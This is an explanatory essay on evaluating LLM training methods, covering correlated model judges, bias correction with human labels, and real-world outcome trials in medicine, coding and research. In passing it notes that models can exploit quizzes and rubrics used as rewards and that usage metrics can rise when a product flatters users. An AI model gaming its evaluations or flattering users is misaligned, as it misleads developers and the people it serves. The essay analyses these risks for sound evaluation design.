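Researchers often use several judges in the hope that their errors will cancel out. This works well only if the judges make different mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how far they do, using five small open models with two prompt styles each, which gave ten judges. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.206. By the same formula as for human raters who judge the same outputs, the panel was worth

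10/(1 + 9 × 0.206) = 3.5

independent judges. This number describes how much averaging reduces random variation. It doesn't mean that any three or four of the judges would do as well as all ten.

As with human raters, ignoring the correlation between votes makes researchers overconfident. In one category of tasks, Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 pairs of responses and tested whether the panel significantly preferred one side. Treating all 1,000 votes as independent gave a significant result in 79% of samples, while treating each pair as one observation gave one in 52%. In two other categories, the two methods differed by at most 2 percentage points. One side was better according to the benchmark's labels, so the extra significant results overstated the evidence but were not false positives.

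Using stronger judges doesn't solve the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91 to 93% of pairs from RewardBench, a set of labelled comparisons. But their errors correlated at 0.56, so the three were worth only about 1.4 independent judges. Across the six leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested, judges from different companies shared errors about as much as judges from the same company (correlations of 0.42 and 0.40). Incorrect benchmark labels, which make all accurate judges appear wrong, may explain part of this. Still, choosing judges from different companies doesn't guarantee independent errors.

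Leading models and small open models shared far fewer errors, with a correlation of only 0.07. Combining six leading models with five small ones made the panel equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, up from 1.9. On RewardBench, though, the majority vote of GPT, Claude and Grok was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for the combined panel. On a second dataset, about the safety of answers, the combined panel did better (71.3% compared with 68.0%). Researchers need some trusted labels to tell which panel works best for their task.

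Like adding human raters, adding judges can't remove a bias that they share.

### Correcting the judge's scores

To find out whether the judge treats the arms differently, researchers need human labels for outputs from both. A sound procedure has five steps.

1. Choose judges that are unrelated to the reward model and to any model that wrote training text for either arm. A panel should include models of different strengths as well as from different companies.
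2. In paired comparisons, show each pair in both orders. Count a win only if the same output wins both times, and otherwise count a tie.
3. Draw a random sample of requests and ask people to judge the outputs from both arms blind, without seeing the judge's verdicts.
4. Compare the judge's verdicts with the human labels separately for each arm.
5. Correct each arm's score, and include the uncertainty of the correction in the final interval.

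The sample has to be random because a sample of hard cases can misrepresent the judge's accuracy. Under one prompt in Crayton's study, 67% of flagged answers in a sample of hard cases contained an unsupported claim, compared with 96% in the balanced sample. Researchers can sample hard cases more often if they know the probability of choosing each case and weight the results accordingly.

One way to correct the score is to solve the pass-rate formula for q:

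q = (observed pass rate + Sp − 1)/(Se + Sp − 1).

For the trained model in the main example, this gives (0.669 + 0.65 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.65 − 1) = 0.58, the true quality. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes how to estimate the two error rates from human labels and calculate a confidence interval for the result.

A judge's error rates can depend on the outputs it reads, so researchers can't assume that rates measured for one agent apply to another (*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, 2026). Reusing error rates from an earlier study or from the control arm saves money but can therefore give the wrong correction. In the main example, using the control's error rates for both arms would leave the false improvement in place.

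**Prediction-powered inference** is a way to correct the score without estimating Se and Sp. For each arm, the simplest version is

corrected score = judge's score on the unlabelled outputs + (human score − judge's score on the labelled outputs).

Suppose the judge grades 10,000 unlabelled outputs from each arm, and people grade another 500. The judge accepts 62.0% of the control's unlabelled outputs and 66.9% of the trained model's. On the control's labelled outputs, the judge accepts 61% and people accept 59%, so subtracting the 2-point difference gives a corrected score of 60.0%. On the trained model's, the judge accepts 68% and people accept 59%, so the corrected score is 57.9%.

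The judge's scores alone would give a gain of 4.9 points, give or take 1.3. The corrected result is a loss of 2.1 points, give or take about 5. The correction removes the false gain, but 500 labels per arm are too few to show that quality fell.

If the judge is poor, this simple version can be less precise than the human labels alone. Ji, Lei and Zrnic (2026), in *Predictions as Surrogates*, fix this by first using the labelled data to learn how to predict the human label from each verdict. For example, if people approve only 70% of the outputs that the judge accepts, an acceptance counts as 0.7 rather than 1. Ji and colleagues prove that, in large samples, their method is at least as precise as using the human labels alone.

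### How many human labels are still necessary

The better a judge predicts human labels, the fewer human labels are needed. With very many judge verdicts, used optimally, the number needed is multiplied by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones. The table applies this to the earlier study that needed 784 comparisons to detect a win rate of 55%, assuming that the judge is equally accurate whichever arm wins.

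| Judge's agreement with human choices | Human comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| No judge | 784 |
| 73% | 618 |
| 78% | 538 |
| 90% | 282 |

The best untrained judge of creative writing would therefore save only about a fifth of the human work. A judge with 90% agreement would save almost two-thirds, but even on MT-Bench, with ties left out, the judges in Norman and colleagues' study reached only about 85%. These figures are also calculated as if the human labels were correct, so the limits of human judgement described in the previous section apply to them too.

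Even with a judge, small differences take many human labels to detect. In the main example, confirming the fall from 60% to 58% would take about 9,500 human labels per arm without the judge and 5,500 with it. For a difference of 5 points, the figures are about 1,500 and 900.

Checking directly whether a judge is more lenient towards one arm also takes many labels. Crayton calculates that detecting a 10-point difference in false-positive rates takes about 292 truly negative cases per arm. If 40% of outputs are bad, researchers need to label about 730 outputs per arm to find that many. Corrections based on small samples can be too imprecise to be much use. With 48 labelled answers per prompt, Crayton's correction reduced one effect from 11.3 points to 3.2, with an interval from −14.6 to 19.7.

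Researchers need fewer human labels when the reported gain is very large. Schultzberg proves that if a judge's accuracy differs between the arms, the observed difference shifts by at most the gap in sensitivity or the gap in specificity, whichever is larger. In the experiment by Yin and colleagues, training on chat scored 31 points higher on AlpacaEval than RLVR on mathematics. If we ignore the length adjustment, that lead could be entirely false only if the judge's sensitivity or specificity differed by at least 31 points between the two models. About a hundred human labels per arm would usually be enough to rule out such a large gap, but not to measure the true lead precisely.

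## What happens when the outputs are used

The human labels used to correct a model judge are still opinions about a text. A lawyer who approves a contract summary doesn't see whether the client who relies on it later misses a deadline. A **consequence measure** records what happens after someone uses an output, such as whether a patient gets the right diagnosis or a research idea works when somebody tries it. In medicine, research and software, consequence measures have often been less favourable than the earlier scores and ratings.

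### A model that knows and a user who doesn't

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that used cases written by physicians. The language models named the condition 95% of the time when given a complete description of a case in one message. People who discussed the cases with a model and then gave their own answers named the condition 34% of the time, no better than people who had no model.

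The models also had to choose the right next step, from treating the problem at home to going to hospital. On their own they chose correctly only 56% of the time, and people using them did so 44% of the time. So even with no user involved, models that diagnosed almost perfectly often gave the wrong advice about what to do.

In *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026) tried to explain the 61-point gap between 95% and 34%. They divide the assumptions behind a medical benchmark into two kinds. *Task assumptions* are about the conversation, for example that users write like physicians and put everything in one message. Researchers can check these by collecting real conversations. *Outcome assumptions* are about what happens afterwards, such as whether people act on the model's answer, and researchers can't check these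 from conversations alone, however many they collect. Raman and colleagues then dropped the assumptions one at a time.

| Situation | Correct condition | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Physician's description, one message | 95% | – |
| User's own description, one message | 83% | 12 |
| User's own description, several messages | 64% | 19 |
| User gives the final answer | 34% | 30 |

The first two drops total 31 points and come from task assumptions, and the remaining 30 points come from outcome assumptions. A benchmark built from real conversations with many messages would therefore have given a score of 64% instead of 95%, which is still almost twice what people achieved.

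The size of each part depends on the order of the steps. Suppose that physicians' descriptions spread over several messages would have given 90%. If we change the number of messages first, that step lowers the score by only 5 points, and the switch to users' own descriptions lowers it by the other 26. Both orders start at 95% and end at 64%, so the total drop is 31 points either way. Changing an assumption can seem to matter little just because changing another one has already lowered the score.

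Raman and colleagues point out that the 31-point total doesn't depend on the order of the two task steps. It does depend on both coming before the outcome step. If people had read the model's answers to the physicians' descriptions and 70% had then named the right condition, outcome assumptions would account for 25 points and task assumptions for 36. The 30 points attributed to outcome assumptions are also a remainder, so they include anything else that differed between the last two rows. "About half" is a fair description of this one trial, but Raman and colleagues don't expect the figures to hold elsewhere.

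The table shows how a benchmark can miss a real gain from a training method as well as show a false one. Training a model to ask about missing symptoms might raise the 64% but leave the 95% unchanged, because the physicians' descriptions leave nothing to ask about. It is hard to guess whether the training would also raise the 34%, since people without any model did about as well.

Medical training doesn't remove the problem. In an older trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 50 physicians worked through written cases. The median score was 76% for those with a language model and 74% for those with only their usual resources, an adjusted difference of 2 points (95% interval −4 to 8). The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

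Raman and colleagues contrast medicine with coding, where they think evaluations represent real use. But maintainers rejected some patches that had passed the tests, which is a reason to doubt this.

### A second opinion in two Nigerian clinics

Both of those trials used written cases. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) studied 660 real visits to two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. A community health worker with a three-year diploma examined each patient and drafted a care plan. A language model commented on the draft, and the worker revised it. A physician at the clinic then examined the same patient independently, decided on the treatment, and later rated both versions of the worker's plan without being told which was which. Research staff also offered tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms.

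The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients after getting the model's feedback, and they reported after 95% of visits that the model had helped them provide better care. Three academic physicians who read the notes but never met the patients also preferred the revised plans. But the physicians who had examined the patients saw almost no difference between the original and revised plans.

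| Measure | First draft | Change after feedback (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Plans with any error, academic reviewers, 59 patients | 63.4% | −15.8 (4.4) |
| Plans with any error, on-site physicians, same 59 patients | 93.2% | −3.6 (4.8) |
| Plans with any error, on-site physicians, 450 patients | 64.2% | −0.9 (1.6) |
| Wrong treatment for the three tested conditions | 7.4% | −0.4 (0.4) |

Abaluck and colleagues chose the 59 patients because the on-site physician had seen serious harm in the first draft or a large change between versions, so those rows don't describe ordinary visits. They do show that two groups of doctors judged the same plans differently. Much of the disagreement concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, for whom the model had recommended more care. The data don't show which group was right. The academic reviewers had more training and may have understood the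 long-term risks better, but the on-site physicians had spoken to the patients and may have known that the extra treatment was unlikely to work.

The laboratory results don't depend on anyone's opinion. After the feedback, health workers dropped 30 malaria tests that would have been negative and one that would have been positive. They added 15 tests for urinary infection and 27 for anaemia, and each set of tests found one case. Because 11% of anaemia tests in the broad screening were positive, Abaluck and colleagues conclude that the model was poor at picking out patients with anaemia, but 27 tests are too few to show this. At an 11% rate, 27 patients picked at random would include one case or none almost a fifth of the time. It is safer to conclude that the feedback didn't noticeably improve the choice of patients to test.

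The health workers were also not very good at picking out the model's better recommendations. The model made 3.8 recommendations per patient, and 53% of them would have brought the plan closer to the physician's. Among the recommendations the workers followed, the figure was 58%. A plan closer to the physician's was not necessarily better, though, because the physicians' own plans missed anaemia about as often as the health workers' did.

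For ethical reasons, no patient received treatment based on a health worker's plan. So, apart from the tests, the trial measured what informed doctors thought would happen to the patients rather than their actual outcomes.

### Research ideas before and after the work

Readers can make a similar mistake with a research proposal, because it can be exciting before anyone knows whether it works. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) took 43 ideas about prompting language models that reviewers had scored as proposals, and tested whether those first impressions would last once the ideas were carried out. Human experts had written 19 of the ideas, and an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written 24. Si and colleagues randomly assigned each idea to a researcher, who spent about 100 hours on it and wrote a short paper. New reviewers then scored the papers from 1 to 10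 without knowing where the ideas came from.

| Score | Human ideas, before → after | AI ideas, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 → 4.9 | 5.8 → 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 → 4.5 | 5.7 → 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 → 4.8 | 6.0 → 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 → 4.0 | 5.4 → 3.4 |

The AI ideas began with a clear lead over the human ideas on all four scores and ended behind on all four. The evidence that the AI ideas' scores fell further is statistically solid, but the evidence that the human ideas ended up better is not. If we treat the 181 reviews as independent, the human ideas score significantly higher on everything except novelty. However, each paper had four or five reviewers, so the reviews aren't independent. When we use one average score per idea, none of the final differences is significant.

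Reviewers of a proposal tend to assume the method will work. One found an AI idea exciting, provided the experiments showed significant improvements. Reviewers of the finished papers could see the results, and they also noticed weak baselines and high computing costs that hardly any proposal reviewers had raised.

Part of the AI proposals' early appeal came from plans for human evaluations that were expensive to run. Six proposals included them, such as asking native speakers to rate a model's cultural sensitivity, but the researchers used automatic evaluations instead to save time and money. Excluding those six proposals doesn't change the main result.

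The rules may have disadvantaged both groups. Researchers could change datasets and other details but had to keep the core method, whereas scientists working on their own ideas would usually change the method if early results were poor. The AI ideas also got slightly less work (94 hours on average, compared with 113), and the model that wrote them is now old. The final scores are still reviewers' opinions, although the reviewers had far more information to judge from.

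The scores ideas received before the research was done correlated only weakly with their scores afterward, and for AI ideas the correlation for excitement was negative. Training against a reward model based on reviewers' reactions to proposals could therefore make a model's proposals sound more exciting, with little effect on whether the research succeeds.

### Whether developers get more done

Software companies care how much working software their developers produce. In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial to test whether AI tools help with this. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI tools. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% interval 2 to 39%), although the developers had expected to be faster. The result is dated because the tools used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet,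 but it is still a good reason to be wary of self-reported speed.

METR (2026) repeated the experiment with newer tools and could not rule out zero effect for either group of developers. Those from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and new recruits took an estimated 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more).

Many developers no longer wanted to take part if they might have to work without AI. Suppose AI cuts the time by 40% on half of a developer's tasks and makes no difference to the rest, so that the true average saving is 20%. If she holds back the tasks that AI speeds up because she doesn't want to do them by hand, the trial will measure no saving. METR also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have changed who signed up. It believes that developers had become faster than in early 2025, but it called its data "only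 very weak evidence" for how much, as quoted in Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*. METR is now redesigning the study.

The alternative is to observe developers in their normal work. METR (2026), in a report on a survey of AI use, describes such data as cheap to collect and wide-ranging, but usually distorted by selection and often hard to interpret. Two large studies from 2026 illustrate these strengths and weaknesses.

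In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer had set a target for each engineer to be merging twice as many pull requests within a year. By April 2026, the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. Some of that increase came from changes that affected everyone at the company. When the researchers compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, and allowed for company-wide changes in each month, output was 1.46 times as high at the April 2026 level of AI use.

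Even this figure depends on the method. Two techniques that compare adopters only with colleagues who hadn't yet adopted gave average gains of about 14% and 18%, neither significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these estimates are too low because the gain grows with experience, and that the techniques attribute the rapid growth of early 2026 to the time period rather than to adoption.

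The company's announced target probably influenced developers, but they don't seem to have simply split their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, yet the load on each reviewer still doubled. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. It doesn't show that the extra code was useful, and He and colleagues don't claim that it was.

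Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the work further towards its users. They matched more than 100,000 developers on GitHub who had adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. The tools they studied range from autocomplete to agents that work unsupervised. For developers using all of them, the estimated increases are:

| Output | Increase |
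|---|---|
| Commits (recorded sets of changes) | 180% |
| Pull requests | 150% |
| Projects worked on | 50% |
| Releases | 30% |

Lines of code rose about seventeenfold, but the closer a measure is to something a user can install, the less it rose. He and colleagues counted pull requests, which are near the top of this table, so a doubling of pull requests may correspond to a much smaller increase in finished software.

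Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with bottlenecks. Someone has to review the code, decide what to build and prepare the release, and more code doesn't give that person more hours. They estimate an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that extra output from one is a poor replacement for the other. In a simplified version with a single stage and equal weights, let x be the amount of code and h the amount of human effort, both starting at 1. Then

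finished output = (½x⁻³ + ½h⁻³)^(−1/3).

If x rises to 2.8 and h stays at 1, output rises by only 24%, and even an infinite x would raise it by 26%. Almost all the benefit of more code comes by the time the amount of code has tripled. After that, only more human effort, or less need for it, can raise output much further.

The number of new apps rose on three of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined and changed little on the fourth. But total use of new apps in the first three months after launch didn't rise on any of them. The extra apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet, and the data can't separate the two explanations.

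Something similar seems to have happened to books. According to Demirer and colleagues, Reimers and Waldfogel (2026) found that language models tripled the number of new books on Amazon between 2022 and 2025, while average quality fell. The average can fall even if every established author improves, as long as enough people who would otherwise never have written a book publish weak ones. The decline therefore doesn't show that authors who used AI wrote worse books than they would have without it.

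### Why a training method is hard to see from here

All these studies measure something closer to what people want than a benchmark score or a win rate, but hardly any provide direct evidence about training methods. Most compare a tool with no tool, and Si and colleagues compare a model with human experts. None compares users given a model trained with a particular method with users given the same model trained without it.

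Observing ordinary use for longer won't supply the missing evidence. He et al. had 28 months of records and tried to estimate the effect of three new models released during that time. As a check, they also estimated the effect of an invented release in August 2025, a month with no launch, and it was as large as the effects of the real ones. Developers' AI use was already growing every month when each model arrived, so the records couldn't show how much of the growth was due to better models. A difference between two training methods would usually be subtler than a difference between two generations of product.

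A randomised comparison of two models would avoid this, and it would be easier to run than METR's trial in one respect: everyone gets an AI model, so developers have no reason to hold back the tasks they'd hate to do by hand. The difficulty would be its size. Suppose a training method raises the share of medical conversations in which the model names the right condition from 64% to 70%, and half of the gain reaches the users, whose own success rises from 34% to 37%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, the trial needs about

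2.8² × (0.34 × 0.66 + 0.37 × 0.63)/0.03² ≈ 4,000

people in each arm. If the whole 6-point gain reached the users, about 1,000 would be enough.

Estimates of serious outcomes are noisier still. The on-site physicians in Nigeria estimated how much more healthy life the patient would lose under each care plan than under the physician's own plan. The average loss was 1,018 hours for the first drafts, and the model's feedback reduced it by an estimated 147 hours, with a standard error of 353. The 95% interval runs from a reduction of about 840 hours to an increase of about 545. Even with 450 patients, the feedback could be very beneficial or considerably harmful, because a few dangerous mistakes dominate the average.

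Trials also take so long that the models they test go out of date. Patients visited the Nigerian clinics between January and May 2025, and the paper appeared in January 2026. This matters less for a training method than for a product, since developers may use the same method on several generations of models. But a method that helped a weak model may do nothing for a strong one, as the experiments on chat showed.

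A trial that finds no effect also doesn't show that the outputs were no better. Because of the bottlenecks that Demirer and colleagues describe, a method could greatly improve a model's code and barely change the number of releases. In the medical trials, the model often had the right answer but the user didn't take it. It helps to also measure what the model wrote, whether the user understood it, and what the user did next. If only the last of these steps fails, more training on diagnosis is unlikely to help, but training the model to explain itself might.

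Finally, some measures of use record only attention. Clicks on an Upworthy headline show that it made people curious, not that they were glad to have read the article. Time spent in an app and return visits can rise because a product helps people or because it flatters them. OpenAI's A/B tests of GPT-4o measured how much people used it. Such figures are tempting because a company can collect them overnight from millions of people.

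### Consequences of writing, advice and research

There is no laboratory test for an essay. Still, for many kinds of open-ended work, researchers could measure something that happens later.

| Work | What researchers could measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries and instructions | Readers' answers to questions about the content, or their mistakes when they follow the instructions | Whoever writes the questions decides what matters |
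| Cover letters and funding proposals | Interviews or grants | The applicant matters more than the letter, and exaggeration may pay |
| Articles and novels | How many readers finish, or buy the next one | Suspense and marketing can produce this without quality |
| Practical advice | Whether the problem is solved some months later | Luck, and people who ignored the advice |
| Personal advice | Whether people regret their decision | Nobody knows how the other choice would have turned out |
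| Research ideas | Results when someone carries them out | About 100 hours of skilled work per idea |
| Research findings | Whether an independent team can replicate them | Trivial findings replicate easily |
| Research programmes | Later use by other scientists | Takes years, and follows fashion |

The test in the first row is the most practical, and it suits the earlier example of contract summaries. Researchers could randomly give each client a summary from one of the two models and ask a week later when the contract ends and how much notice the client must give. A summary that read well but left out the notice period would fail, whatever the lawyers had thought of it. The researchers should write the questions from the contract before they see either summary. They should also keep the questions out of training, because models can exploit a quiz as they exploit a rubric.

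A trial that randomised applicants could correctly show that better cover letters helped the people who sent them, but still overstate how much the training method would help applicants as a whole. The letters may get those people more interviews at the expense of other applicants. If everyone used the same model, employers would still have the same number of jobs, so the measured benefit might disappear.

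In studies of advice, dropout can distort the results. People whose plans went badly may be less willing to answer a survey six months later. If one model gives riskier advice, the survey would then miss more of its failures. Researchers can reduce this bias by using records that don't depend on a reply, such as missed payments or hospital visits, if participants consent.

In research, the findings most likely to replicate are often not the most important. A model that proposes only safe variations on known experiments would have an excellent replication rate. An evaluation therefore also needs at least one measure of whether the findings were worth having. For new work, that usually means asking experts again after showing them the results.

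For some writing, no later outcome would test quality better than the reader's response. If a poem about a mailman moves its readers, it has done what the person who asked for it wanted. For such writing, a careful preference study is the most direct test available of whether the output worked.

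## Which combination of studies supports which claim

For each claim, the table lists the minimum evidence needed to support it, what each piece of evidence rules out, and which questions remain even with all of it.

| Claim | Evidence needed | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark claim | Arms from the same starting model | Differences in size, data or age |
| | Problems that neither arm has seen | Memorised answers |
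| | Several training runs and enough problems | Luck |
| | *Still open* | *Whether anything but this type of problem improved* |
| Quality claim | Arms from the same starting model, with several training runs | The same differences, and luck |
| | A random sample of real requests | Tasks that happen to suit the method |
| | A control for format and length | A taste for longer or tidier outputs |
| | Blinded experts with time to check | Loyalty to a brand, and persuasive errors |
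| | A second measure with a different weakness | A bias in the experts' verdicts |
| | *Still open* | *Other tasks and starting models, and whether users benefit* |
| Prediction claim | Benchmark and quality effects for many methods of one class, including failures | A coincidence in one method, and selective publication |
| | A correction for noise, and a test on methods left out of the estimate | A link that looks weaker or stronger than it is |
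| | Random audits afterwards | A link that breaks once developers rely on it |
| | *Still open* | *Methods of another class* |

The quality claim doesn't depend on the benchmark claim. A method could make reports better without raising any benchmark score, and the evidence in the middle of the table would still establish that the reports had improved.

Published studies usually have some of these components. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which describes a method for training an agent to write research reports, is more careful than most. It used different model judges for evaluation from the one that supplied the reward, and three people with research experience also compared 30 pairs of reports blind. On factual support, the new agent won 15 pairs, tied 8 and lost 7, a win rate of 63% with ties counted as half a win. The 95% interval runs from about 49% to 78%, so this result alone could be luck.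 The comparison also doesn't isolate the method, because the opponent was the closest matching agent, DR Tulu-8B, rather than the same model without the training.

### Why different weaknesses matter

Suppose a training method has an even chance of improving reports. A model judge reports a gain 80% of the time when the reports really are better and 30% of the time when they aren't. If the judge reports a gain, the chance of a real improvement rises to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.3), or 73%. A second judge that always makes the same mistakes as the first would leave the chance at 73%. If equally accurate experts whose mistakes are unrelated to the judge's also report a gain, the chance rises to 0.8²/(0.8² + 0.3²), or 88%.

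Psychologists have a standard way to check whether measures share a weakness. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed measuring several traits, each by several methods, and putting all the correlations in one table. In the invented example below, experts and a model judge both score the accuracy and clarity of the same reports.

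| | Experts: accuracy | Experts: clarity | Judge: accuracy | Judge: clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts: accuracy | (0.80) | | | |
| Experts: clarity | 0.38 | (0.80) | | |
| Judge: accuracy | 0.49 | 0.15 | (0.80) | |
| Judge: clarity | 0.15 | 0.49 | 0.52 | (0.80) |

The numbers in brackets are reliabilities. Agreement between the experts and the judge is moderate on the same attribute, at 0.49, and very low across different attributes, at 0.15, as it should be. But the judge's accuracy scores agree more with its own clarity scores, at 0.52, than with the experts' accuracy scores.

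To produce this matrix, I would be wrong to assume a bad judge.

A fairly ordinary halo effect can make a judge's scores for accuracy and clarity more closely correlated than the qualities themselves. In this example, 40% of the variation in the judge's scores comes from the attribute being scored, 40% from the judge's general impression of the report, and 20% from noise. For the experts, the shares are 60%, 20% and 20%. If real accuracy and real clarity have a correlation of 0.3, the judge's two scores correlate at 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.52. When such a judge reports gains in both accuracy and clarity, the two gains mostly reflect the same favourable impression.

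*Mind2Report* (2026) compares automatic scores with expert ratings. Its hallucination score correlated at −0.83 with experts' ratings of reliability and −0.41 with their ratings of quality (negative because a lower hallucination score is better). Its structure score showed the opposite pattern, correlating more strongly with quality (0.62) than with reliability (0.29). The two scores therefore measure at least partly different things.

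Benchmarks often rank models similarly because they share a score format more than because they measure the same concept. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) compared the rankings of 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Among the benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, when they distinguished three score formats, sharing a format mattered about twice as much as sharing a concept (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). When they distinguished only benchmarks with a model judge from the rest, sharing a format mattered much more (0.526) and sharing a concept no longer helped (−0.058). For example, one multiple-choice test of refusal ranked models more like other multiple-choice tests than like the refusal tests that used a judge. Existing benchmarks don't pair every concept with every format, so the regression can't cleanly separate the two effects. Still,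 two judge-scored benchmarks with different names may provide little more evidence than one.

If a judge finds that a training method improved the accuracy, clarity and coverage of reports, but experts find no change in any of them, the gain probably reflects how the judge scores, not better reports. If experts, the judge and a check of the sources all find better accuracy and unchanged clarity, the method probably did improve accuracy.

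Two measures count as separate only if whoever makes one can't see the results of the other. To validate a judge of research reports, *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026) showed annotators the judge's scores and reasoning, which they called reasonable 97.5% of the time. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), experts compared pairs of research reports independently, and the judge matched an individual expert's choice 68% of the time. The tasks differ, but accepting a plausible verdict is much easier than reaching the same one unprompted.

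A measure can also be informative and still add little to what researchers already know. In *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) had agents write tests for software bugs. They already knew whether each test failed on the faulty code and what the agent's work had cost. They asked how much a judge's rating of the agent's steps would add when predicting an outcome hidden from both agent and judge. A test met this outcome if it passed with the real fix in place, passed again on a second run, and still failed after an unrelated change. Only 29% of the tests that failed on the faulty code met it.

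The researchers scored predictions by the chance that a random success gets a higher predicted value than a random failure. The largest judge raised this chance by 5 percentage points, while four smaller judges had no detectable effect. Simple counts, such as the number of files the agent had read, could replace more than half of the largest judge's contribution. Telling that judge whether the test had failed on the faulty code made its own ratings look 10 points better, although this gave it no new information about the agent's working steps.

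### A study of research reports

Suppose a developer has a research agent, a model that searches the web and writes reports with citations. The developer trains it with RLVR on 10,000 questions that each take several searches but have one short answer. The agent's scores on similar questions rise, and the developer claims that it now writes better research reports. To test this claim, researchers need an experiment with four arms.

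| Arm | Further training | What a comparison with RLVR shows |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | None | Whether the method improves reports |
| RLVR | A check accepts or rejects the final answer | – |
| Reward-model control | The same questions, but a reward model scores the whole response | Whether the check did better than another reward at the same cost |
| Format control | A short run that rewards only the length, layout and number of citations typical of the RLVR reports | Whether the gain goes beyond appearance |

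The starting model should already be able to answer requests, because a base model would gain a lot just from learning to do so. The RLVR arm and the reward-model control should use the same total compute, including what the reward model uses, so the control may get fewer training steps. The format control preserves the benefit of useful extra content, which statistical style control does not. If RLVR reports are longer because they contain more findings, they should still beat equally long reports without those findings.

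Each trained arm needs three separate training runs. With one run per arm, researchers would learn which of the two models is better, but not whether its training method is better, because one of the models may have had a lucky run.

The researchers draw 390 requests at random from real use, with consent and at most one from each user. They include only fields in which they can hire experts, such as public health and economics, so the claim covers only those fields. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks and found random sampling in only 17.1% of them.

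**Experts.** *CompareDR* (2026) is a good template. The reviewer gets the request, definitions of the attributes and two anonymised reports, but no machine verdicts. The reviewer then chooses A, B or a tie overall and for each attribute. In this study, the expert judges overall usefulness and clarity. Accuracy needs a more direct check, so the expert also traces ten randomly chosen factual claims from each report to their sources. The tracing takes about an hour, plus half an hour of reading.

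Separate checks of this kind are more reliable than an overall choice. In *The Alien Space of Science*, two experts agreed on which report was better only 58% of the time, a kappa of about 0.16 if chance agreement is 50%. In *FinResearchBench II* (2026), financial analysts who judged reports against individual criteria had an average kappa of 0.62.

The judge is a panel of models unrelated to either reward, and it compares the same pairs in both orders. The researchers then calibrate it against the experts separately for each pair of arms, because a validation across different products can't replace this calibration. *DRBench Pro* (2026), for example, reports correlations of 0.78 to 0.83 between its scores and expert assessments for 72 reports from six different agents. A judge could rank those agents well and still be biased towards one of two versions of the same agent.

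If the panel agrees with experts on 68% of pairs, it reduces the number of expert comparisons needed by only about 13%. It will be useful mainly in later studies, if it turns out to treat the arms alike.

The consequence measure is a quiz that tests whether readers come away from a report with correct beliefs, though not whether their later decisions turn out well. Before any reports exist, a specialist uses primary sources to write five questions for each request, covering what the person who asked would need to know. The researchers keep the questions sealed. Later, readers get 20 minutes with a report from either the starting model or the RLVR arm, then answer the questions without it. The time limit matters because longer reports take more time to read.

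### What to fix in advance

A pilot of 40 pairs, some with planted errors, shows whether 90 minutes is enough and whether the instructions work. The researchers then publish their rules and collect new data. Yan and colleagues similarly made two choices after looking at a pilot, then re-estimated their confirmatory results on data collected later.

The smallest effects that matter here are a 60% win rate for usefulness and a 5-point rise in quiz scores. A developer could reasonably choose other values, but only before seeing the results.

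| Measure | Result needed |
|---|---|
| Usefulness | The 95% interval for the win rate lies above 50%, against both the starting model and the format control |
| Accuracy | The interval rules out a rise of more than 3 points in the share of unsupported claims, compared with the starting model |
| Clarity | The interval rules out a win rate below 40% against the starting model |
| Quiz | The interval lies above zero; needed only for the further claim that the reports help readers |

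If the whole interval for usefulness lies below 60%, the researchers conclude that any gain is too small to matter. With the sample size below, only estimates between about 54% and 56% would be inconclusive.

### Size and cost

With 390 comparisons, the win rate has a standard error of 2.5 points from the experts' votes alone. If the true win rate also varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 3 points, averaging three runs reduces that to 1.7 points, and the combined standard error is √(2.5² + 1.7²), or about 3.1 points. With a true win rate of 60%, the confidence interval then has a 90% chance of lying entirely above 50%, compared with 72% for one run per arm. Three runs are too few to measure the variation between runs, so the 3-point figure has to come from earlier experiments or be stated as an assumption.

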